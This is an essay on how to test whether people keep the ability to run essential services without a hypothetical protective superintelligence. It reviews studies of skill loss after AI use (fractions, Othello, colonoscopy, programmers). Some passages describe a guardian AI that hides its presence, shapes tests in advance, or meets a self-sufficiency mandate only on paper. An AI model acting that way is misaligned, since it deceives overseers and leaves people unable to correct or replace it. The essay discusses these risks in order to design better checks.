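# Testing what people can do without a guardian AI

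## What a test without the guardian AI has to show

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) that protects humanity from catastrophic risks and that people come to depend on. It might catch an engineered pathogen before it spreads, or stop anyone from building a more dangerous machine. Nobody has built such a system, but writers on the long-term future have discussed versions of it since at least 2011. A long-standing worry is that the people it protects would forget how to look after themselves. One remedy would be to require the guardian to keep people able to live without it. That requirement does little good unless somebody can check whether the guardian has met it, and this is difficult because a superintelligence could affect a test of human ability even while it is switched off.

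### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a detailed early version, the "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, and that as it advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do greater damage, faster than governments can keep watch. A modestly superintelligent protector seemed to him easier to build than a machine that would reliably bring about a good future, so he proposed building the protector to buy time. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its work, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

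Goertzel chose the metaphor deliberately, because a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves. But children grow up by learning to do what the nanny did for them. Nothing on his list of goals requires people to learn to do what the AI does, and its successor is another machine. He suggested launching the nanny again if the 200 years ran out with the hard problems unsolved, and his *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) allows for one that holds off runaway machine intelligence forever. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, that making such a system safe would mean solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence friendly. If they are right, people would have good reason to want a way out of the arrangement.

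*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, summarises several AIs similar to the nanny that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. A "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in that world could sincerely but wrongly believe that they manage their own affairs, and it would be hard for them to arrange a test without the guardian because they could not find it.

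Some people still hope for a guardian AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to five speakers the view that superintelligent AI would rescue humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

### Why people would come to depend on it

People can become dependent on AI without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world with no single guardian, in which many AI systems gradually take over work in the economy, culture and government. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that do not. The paper also describes anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers and students stop paying for training in a task once they expect a machine to take it over. The same incentive would presumably apply to a guardian's specialities. If the guardian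 had stopped every outbreak for thirty years, it is hard to see who would pay to train a new generation of epidemiologists.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how a sensible organisation can also lose the skill it needs when automation fails. It models staff who look for errors alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a unit of human skill catches while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less skill. In the simulation, replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raised detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent in normal operation. But when the checker first failed, staff who had worked with the strongest one caught only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for those who had worked with the weakest. These figures depend on parameters Gan and Gan chose, and the result requires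 the checker to be a substitute for human skill, whereas some tools make expertise more valuable. A guardian that handles a danger from start to finish seems much more like a substitute.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the end point enfeeblement. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) recounts Russell's fear that people will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks people would also lose something more basic, the capacity to care about a project enough to take it on. That possibility is a problem for testers, because an exam can show that people are able to run a power station without showing that anyone would turn up to do it.

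### The mandate, and how to meet it on paper

A self-sufficiency mandate requires the guardian AI to keep people able to survive and govern themselves without it. Russell described a small-scale version in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, saying that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents eventually do. For a whole society, the mandate would cover people's ability to supply their own water, food, power and medicine, to deal with the dangers the guardian had been handling, and to reach decisions in their legislatures without its advice.

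People might need all this because the guardian broke down, because it left on schedule, as Goertzel's is meant to, or because they concluded that its goals were wrong and wanted to switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut an AI down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would spot a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

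Hollow compliance means meeting the mandate on paper, for example through training and passed tests, while people stay dependent. It can happen without a scheming superintelligence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes an ordinary commercial form, in which financial firms name "human oversight" as their fallback if an AI system fails. Shelby calls the fallback fictional if the firm has let the manual process deteriorate or no longer employs people who could run it, regardless of what is written in the firm's register. Something similar nearly happened in aviation. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, and that in 2016 government auditors found the agency poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

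Outside certification helps only if the certifier inspects how people actually work alongside the AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a study of AI liability insurance, concludes that unless underwriters do this, more insurance does not help buyers tell whether human competence has been preserved or lost. Gan and Gan note a related gap in the European Union's AI Act, which requires competent, trained human overseers for high-risk systems but does not specify how they are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

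The usual proposal is regular practice. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has teams schedule periodic human-only cycles for work they normally delegate. American reactor operators already follow a stricter rule, which requires them to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. But practice alone may not be enough. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), an index of human capability settled at 0.159 when people worked with a very capable AI and no practice rule, and at 0.305 when one workday in five was free of AI. Both figures are well below 0.5, the simulation's threshold for resilience. So a guardian could enforce the practice days, report every hour, and still leave people unable to cope. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that defence and aerospace measure unaided performance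 as an indicator of readiness, alongside the condition of the equipment. This is the right thing to measure, provided "unaided" is defined correctly.

### Three ways an AI can be present in a test

Unaided capability is what people can do when the AI gives no help, will not rescue them and has not arranged the result. Each condition rules out a different way the AI could be involved.

Live help is anything the AI does during the test that improves the result, including background work such as filtering alarms. Standby rescue is help the AI does not give during the test but would give if people failed. It can change how people behave even if the AI does nothing. Advance influence is the effect on the test of what the AI did before it was switched off, such as writing manuals or promoting people.

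Organisations that run dangerous or essential systems have several ways of taking a support away. In an AI-off exercise, people do their normal work for a period with the AI disabled. In an unannounced exercise, participants do not know the date or content beforehand. An isolated trial takes place somewhere physically cut off from the support. Failure injection means deliberately breaking part of a working system to see how the rest of the system and its operators respond. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to injected failures. All of these can remove live help if the organisers are thorough, but removing the other two kinds of presence takes more than switching the AI off.

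Suppose a waterworks crew repairs burst mains, stuck valves and failed pumps, and a guardian AI normally diagnoses the faults and recommends repairs. An inspector measures how often the crew fixes a fault within an hour under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions (invented) | Fixed within an hour | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI working normally | 98% | How good is the service people get today? |
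| AI silent, its dashboards still running | 90% | Can the crew choose a repair without advice? |
| Dashboards off, crew knows the AI would rescue them | 70% | Can the crew find the fault as well, when a mistake would cost little? |
| Dashboards off, no rescue | 40% | What can the crew do when nobody will put a mistake right? |

In the second row, the crew still has live help from the AI, which produces the dashboards that sort thousands of sensor readings and show the crew where to dig. Turning the dashboards off lowers the figure from 90 percent to 70. An inspector who stops at the second row would probably call it an AI-off exercise and report that the crew loses only eight points without the AI.

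The reason for the drop from 70 to 40 is less obvious, since the AI does nothing in either case. A wrong guess has worse consequences when no rescue is coming. A crew that expects rescue can close a valve on a hunch, because they know the AI will step in before a hospital loses pressure. Without that assurance, they trace the pipe by hand first and don't finish within the hour. (Other crews might get careless when they expect rescue and do better without it; the direction of the effect in this example is an assumption.) If the mandate required 65 percent, the waterworks would pass under three of the four conditions and fail under the one the mandate is about.

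Even the 40 percent only approximates what the crew can do unaided. The guardian may have replaced the worst pumps in the spring, leaving the crew an easy set of faults, or it may have picked the crew. If the guardian went away, the crew would also face faults that the guardian had been preventing. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same human checkers with and without the aid, on cases they have not seen and of the kind an interruption would bring. They also count false alarms, because a checker who rejects everything misses no errors, just as a waterworks crew could stop every leak by shutting off the district's water.

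A one-day test doesn't show how people's skill changes over time. In the Gan and Gan simulation, staff caught 21.5 percent of errors at the start of the interruption and 71.5 percent ten periods later, as they relearned, so a figure from the first day can badly understate what people could do after a year. But they have to get through that year first. Suppose a tenth of a group's skill fades each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the group needs a skill level of 1 throughout, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, because a group that starts at 1 falls short after one period.

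### The objection from tools

Someone could reasonably argue that this test measures the wrong thing, because human capability has always depended on tools. Hospitals don't test surgeons without instruments, and a surgeon who did badly without them would not be a bad surgeon. On this view, the crew's real ability is the 98 percent it reaches with the guardian AI, and the 40 percent it reaches without it matters little.

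For most purposes that is correct. If the question is who should mend the pipes next week, 98 percent is the figure to use. But the mandate concerns the case in which the guardian is gone, so the test should leave the crew their wrenches, pumps and any software that would keep running without it. A hospital preparing for a power cut likewise lets its surgeons keep their scalpels and checks what happens when the lights go out. The comparison with instruments is also weak in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a calculator took over arithmetic but a person still had to understand when to apply it, whereas AI can increasingly do both. A surgeon who loses a scalpel still knows how to operate and can get another. If the guardian supplied the judgement as well as the instrument, the crew have much less left when it goes.

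The objection still leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as part of the guardian. A pump controller that the guardian designed, and that no living engineer understands, might run for years without the guardian or fail within a week. Sienicki and Sienicki require fallback capacity to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is there to cover, which seems the right condition here. A simpler AI that met that condition would be a legitimate tool. Gan and Gan concede that human reserves are only one response to a lost checker, and that an organisation may be able to use a second checker, postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts. A single waterworks has those options, but a civilisation that has lost its guardian has no outside experts to call and cannot suspend its water supply while it trains new ones.

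In each of the following cases, somebody took away a real support, such as an AI tool, an autopilot, a computing service, the power grid or contact with the outside world. The cases show which kinds of help each testing method removes and which it leaves in place. None of these supports could plan a rescue or prepare for its own absence, so applying any lesson from them to a guardian AI requires a separate argument.

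## Experiments that take AI away from people who have used it

The most direct way to find out what people can do without an AI is to let them use one, take it away, and give them more work of the same kind. Researchers have done this with adults solving fractions and playing board games, and with doctors searching for growths in the bowel. Some found that people did worse afterwards than if they had never used the AI, and others found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams used for comparison. Scores from people who have just lost an AI mean little without an estimate of how well they would have done if they had never had it.

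### Fractions with a chatbot in the sidebar

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 US participants from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. Roughly half of them had OpenAI's chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, there was no penalty for wrong answers, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

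"Without warning" needs a small qualification. The instructions told the AI group at the start that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, so people knew they would lose it but not when. (Flight simulators give better evidence on what real surprise does to a trained response.)

| Last three problems, no AI for anyone | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
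|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded participants. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

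That imbalance could account for the whole gap. If everyone the researchers dropped would have solved none of the last three problems, including them would bring the control group to 54 percent and the AI group to 55 percent. This is a worst case, since some of them may have failed only the attention check, but people who can't solve three out of twelve fraction problems would presumably not have scored much above zero.

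Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and designed Experiment 2 to remove it. All 667 participants first took a pretest of three easy problems without help. The researchers dropped only people who failed the attention check or solved none of the three, which removed similar shares of the AI group (11.7 percent) and the control group (12.9 percent). They also gave the control group a dummy sidebar containing worked solutions to the pretest problems, which everybody had already seen. The sidebar disappeared before the last three problems, just as the chatbot did.

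With these repairs, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. If the AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about twice in a hundred tries. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78 percent and the control group 85 percent. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

Experiment 3 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The 201 participants answered one pretest question, then five questions with or without the chatbot, then three alone. The control group again had a dummy sidebar, this time with general tips. The gap in correct answers was 13 points, and people in the AI group skipped more often. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. This included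 people who gave up by clicking an answer at random and so would not have used the skip button. But only 168 people remained after exclusions, and one pretest question is a weak check that the two groups started out equally able.

### Lost skill, lost effort and a missing tool

When the AI is taken away, scores may fall because people have less skill than they would otherwise have had, because they have the skill but don't bother to use it, or because losing a tool in the middle of a task disrupts them for a few minutes. The difference matters to anyone checking a self-sufficiency mandate. Disruption passes by itself, and effort may return when something important is at stake, but lost skill takes training to restore, and people who have just lost their guardian AI may not have time to train.

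A pretest and a control group address skill. The pretest checks that the groups start level, and the control group gives an estimate of what the AI users would have scored without the AI. Even then, a gap need not mean that anyone has lost anything. While many in the AI group copied answers, the control group in Experiment 2 did 11 problems by hand, so it arrived at the last three with more practice. Missed practice seems a more likely explanation than forgetting, given that the whole session lasted about 15 minutes. (Over a few decades with a guardian AI the distinction would matter less, because people born after its arrival might never have practised in the first place.)

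Liu and colleagues use the skip rate to measure effort. Since a wrong guess carried no penalty, they reason that a person who skipped had decided not to engage. Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In Experiment 2, the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, and the control group about 83 percent. Some of those attempts may have been half-hearted, which the skip rate doesn't count. Paying people for correct answers would separate skill from effort more cleanly, because if the gap then closed, it would show that the AI group had the skill all along.

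The dummy sidebar only partly controls for disruption. Both groups saw a panel vanish, so the change in the screen can't explain the difference between them, but losing three worked examples is much less disruptive than losing an assistant that answers everything. Testing people again a day later would better show whether the drop lasts. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect persists for hours or days.

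Testing people just after they use an AI can show a growing loss of accuracy even when testing them beforehand shows only that they aren't learning much. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks that tested people at both points. Their accuracy before the AI's help showed no detectable improvement from session to session, while their accuracy on new items immediately after using it got worse over the weeks.

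How people used the chatbot seems to matter too. In Experiment 2, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the last three problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the control group. These differences alone don't establish that asking for answers causes the harm or that hints are harmless.

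But the remaining 12 percent, who said they hadn't used the chatbot at all, solved 89 percent, well above the control group's 77 percent. Probably, people who were already good at fractions didn't use the chatbot. The pretest found no significant difference between these groups, but three easy problems can't distinguish a competent person from a very good one. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not be causal.

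A classroom trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) gives firmer support for the distinction, because the researchers decided which kind of help students got. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Access raised practice scores by 48 percent, but the students who had used GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than the control group in a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that a tutor built to guide students through the problems avoided most of that harm.

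### Othello players who lost nothing

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found no such drop in a similar test with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs on 64 squares. Participants played the end of a game against a computer opponent. One group of 111 people could consult GPT-5.5, which the researchers had given the best next move, and a baseline group of 100 played alone. The AI group finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the baseline group. Both groups then played two new endgames without AI. The AI group averaged 0.25 more discs per game than the baseline group, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

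So the Othello study found no reliable advantage or loss once the AI was gone. But the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. In Experiment 2 of Liu and colleagues, the AI group fell behind by a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An equivalent loss in the Othello study would be roughly 0.6 discs, which is right at the edge of the interval, so the study could easily have missed a small loss.

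The results may differ because the participants started with different levels of skill. Most adults have learned fractions at school, and Li and colleagues screened out skilled Othello players. Beginners have little skill to lose, and may learn enough from an expert's advice to make up for the missed practice. The Othello players also filled in a questionnaire before they continued alone, which gave them a few minutes to get over losing the chatbot. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both are reasons to be cautious about applying the Othello result to people who already know a job.

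Results varied widely between players. One participant asked the chatbot "[W]here?!" and then "now?" four times, in a conversation that took 68 seconds. That player won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone, below the median of 28.5. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs, and complained that the assistant was not helpful, but then tied for the best unaided score in the study, 36. Across the group, people who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it.

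Players who explained their own reasoning in at least 40 percent of their messages later beat the baseline group by 1.78 discs per game. As with the hint-seekers, this may only mean that thoughtful players both explain themselves and play well. Li and colleagues tried to adjust for earlier ability with measures that included each player's unaided first move, but they admit that these measures were weak.

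The AI group also rated their success in the unaided games higher than the baseline group did (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups had played about equally well. This is a problem for checking a self-sufficiency mandate by survey, because people who have recently had good help may sincerely overestimate how well they manage without it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

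Fractions and board games are artificial tasks, and fifteen minutes is a short time. Colonoscopy offers evidence from professionals at work. An endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. As the endoscopist looks, an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

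Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. ("Deskilling" means losing a skill because a machine has taken over the work.) Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years. The centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the system was installed.

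In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This study shows why a tester needs a baseline from before the AI was introduced. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. An inspector who arrived in early 2022 and compared days with and without AI would have reported that it added about three points. The inspector would have missed that the same doctors had been finding adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations a few months earlier, without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit in this way, by comparing it with doctors whom the AI had already made worse.

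Comparing results with a baseline from an earlier period can mislead, because other things may have changed since. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have missed more growths because they had less time or were more tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

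Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and that hurried inspections could lower the detection rate considerably. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the patients examined without AI after the system arrived were chosen at random. Chance may also have affected the centres' results, since those with the highest rates beforehand fell furthest, as one would expect if some of them had just had an unusually good three months.

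Doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI (25.3 percent) than they had without it a few months before (28.4 percent), which is odd if the AI helps. Their skill may have fallen so far that the AI made up only part of the loss, or something else, such as the workload, may have lowered detection on days with and without AI. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

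In a letter published under the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors changed but object to calling it a loss. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may reasonably spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation. It may be good medicine while the AI is running, but the attention doctors have moved elsewhere is still missing when the AI is removed, which is what matters when testing how they perform without it. Van de Sande and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of work with it disabled. Budzyń, Romańczyk and a co-author replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must now establish whether the effect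 is real.

### Two studies that found no decline

A Japanese study had a more reassuring result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, concluded that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. The study followed them for three years, and the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 colonoscopies, and kept a running tally of the doctors' performance. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of examinations before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while those with lower starting rates showed no significant change.

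Three years is much better than three months for seeing whether a skill erodes, but it also gives doctors more time to practice. Practice could have raised their detection rate while reliance on AI lowered it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a favorable editorial on the findings, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

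Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, observed that doctors working without AI in the study had found significantly more invasive cancers, and suggested that the AI was distracting its users with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the tumours were too large for AI to make much difference to finding them. They thought it more likely that the patients differed in ways nobody had measured. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens the study. If the matching left one group with more cancers, it may also have left the groups unequal in adenomas, which makes the detection rates harder to trust.

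*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a proper removal experiment. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed order of phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The study measured performance slightly differently, as the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

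| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

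This is weaker evidence than it looks for the experienced doctors, who are the ones comparable to the Polish endoscopists. The AI had not raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. The uncertainty around their final figure ranges from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. Their examinations after the AI was removed took place on average 17 months later than those before it was introduced, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

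The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps regular use of AI weakens doctors' habit of searching, and the habit returns after they stop using it. The Norwegian examinations without AI took place on average four to six months after those with it, which left time for the kind of recovery Gan and Gan simulated. An average over the whole phase without AI could hide worse performance in the first week.

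Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who trained with AI had better results in their later independent work, though they followed only six people. Together, the colonoscopy studies don't establish whether using AI makes doctors worse when they later work without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order. This would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of time, provided each period was long enough for old habits to return.

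### From a drop in score to a level of ability

Even a perfect trial of this kind would give only a rough estimate of unaided capability, with errors in both directions. If reliance on AI erodes skills gradually, short exposure probably makes the loss look too small. Low stakes probably make it look too large, because a participant who skips a fraction problem on Prolific loses nothing, but might try much harder if a child's dose of medicine depended on the answer. The experiments also leave out people who refuse to work without the AI.

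Online experiments have trouble ensuring that people work unaided, even when the AI help is live. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools or calculators, and accepted answers only as fractions to discourage calculator use, but the participants were at their own computers. Anyone who cheated would have made unaided ability look better than it was. The Polish centres did not have to rely on participants' honesty, because their AI switched off automatically.

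But the AI came back on another day. This is milder than standby rescue, because the AI's return did nothing for a patient whose adenoma the doctor had missed the day before. Expecting it back may still have affected how the doctors worked. Someone who expects the AI to return has little reason to relearn an old way of searching, but might do so if it were gone for good. If so, the Polish figure understates what the doctors could do after the AI was permanently removed and they had time to adjust.

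These studies measure whether people do worse than before, or worse than a control group, but a self-sufficiency mandate requires that people have enough ability to survive. People could lose a fifth of their skill and still have enough, or have too little without losing any. Zhou notes that American endoscopists now have a target detection rate of 35 percent. The Polish doctors were below that before the AI arrived, so regaining all the skill they lost would still leave them short of it. This comparison is rough, because the two countries' patients differ. To judge a mandate, somebody has to decide what level of ability is enough, because comparing people with a control group doesn't establish that level.

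A baseline would still help to show whether the guardian AI caused a shortfall, but it would be much harder to get than in Poland, where the researchers only had to look up records from three months earlier. After thirty years under a guardian, the old records would describe people who had retired and equipment that no longer existed. The obvious precaution is to measure people's abilities before the guardian starts work, and then to introduce it in some districts later than in others so that the districts can be compared.

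Leaving some districts without the guardian could work for skills such as repairing water mains, because those districts would have to do their own repairs. It would not work for pandemics, because if the guardian stopped an outbreak in one district, it would also protect the neighbouring district, whose epidemiologists would get no more practice than anyone else's.

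## Volunteers who refuse to work without AI, and outages nobody planned

Researchers are finding it harder to recruit working professionals who will agree to give up AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem while studying how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first study, which used data from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers did not want to work without AI.

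### How the most dependent people drop out

The second study covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. The developers chose the tasks themselves from their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The difference in average time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't should have shown how much the AI helped.

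But random assignment can only balance the tasks that people submit. In METR's survey, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to join the study. Some who joined were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so they are also missing from the average.

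A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 3 hours with AI and 4 without, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Doing all ten without AI takes 56 hours instead of 29, nearly twice as long. If the developer holds back the tenth, the totals are 36 hours and 27, and working without AI seems to take only a third longer.

METR's raw estimates are that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers from the first study and by 4 percent for new recruits, though both are uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. An organisation studying productivity would therefore underrate a useful tool. The same bias is more dangerous for an inspector checking a self-sufficiency mandate, who would overestimate how well people cope without AI because those who cope worst are likely to be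 the ones who refuse to take part.

Imagine that a waterworks with 100 technicians asks for volunteers to spend a week without the guardian AI.

| Technicians (invented) | Number | Faults they can fix without AI | Number who volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely use the AI | 40 | 80% | 36 |
| Use it for difficult faults | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Use it for everything | 30 | 10% | 3 |

If everyone faces the same number of faults, the whole staff can fix 50 percent of them without AI. The 54 volunteers fix 68 percent, so this waterworks would pass a mandate that required 65 percent. Testing a bigger waterworks wouldn't help, because the same kind of people would stay away. A cautious inspector could count every fault given to an absentee as a failure, which lowers the figure to 37 percent. Counting them all as successes raises it to 83 percent. Without knowing more about the absentees, the inspector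 can only say that the true figure is between these two, which doesn't settle whether the waterworks meets the mandate.

The developers' refusals to work without AI are better evidence of what they prefer than of what they can do. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Somebody who hates the walk can still do it, and most of these developers had learned to program long before AI could do it for them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

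METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to join. A government could prevent refusals by making an AI-off exercise compulsory, but it would still have trouble with people who turned up and put off their work.

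### Waiting for the AI to come back

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a study at KAIST in South Korea, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users of large language models (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to go without them for four working days. Participants wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and gave an interview afterwards. The researchers excluded one of the 11 recruits for not following the rules. The remaining ten included six students, a DJ and a junior software developer.

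Some participants waited for the study to end instead of working without AI, which is the most useful result for anyone designing a test. A graduate student in computer science admitted to "putting things off" and planned to start on them now that the study was over. An undergraduate gave up on jobs such as organising information, and said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. This student had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that they could, so the study included them only in a week when they didn't need that skill.

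Others managed differently. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime, and the computer science student stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to a professor. Two participants asked other people for help and found it better than the AI's. The study had only ten participants and didn't measure their output, so it can't show how common postponement is. Oh and colleagues think people have organised their work around instant help, and that this only becomes visible when the help stops. They don't treat the difficulties as lost skill.

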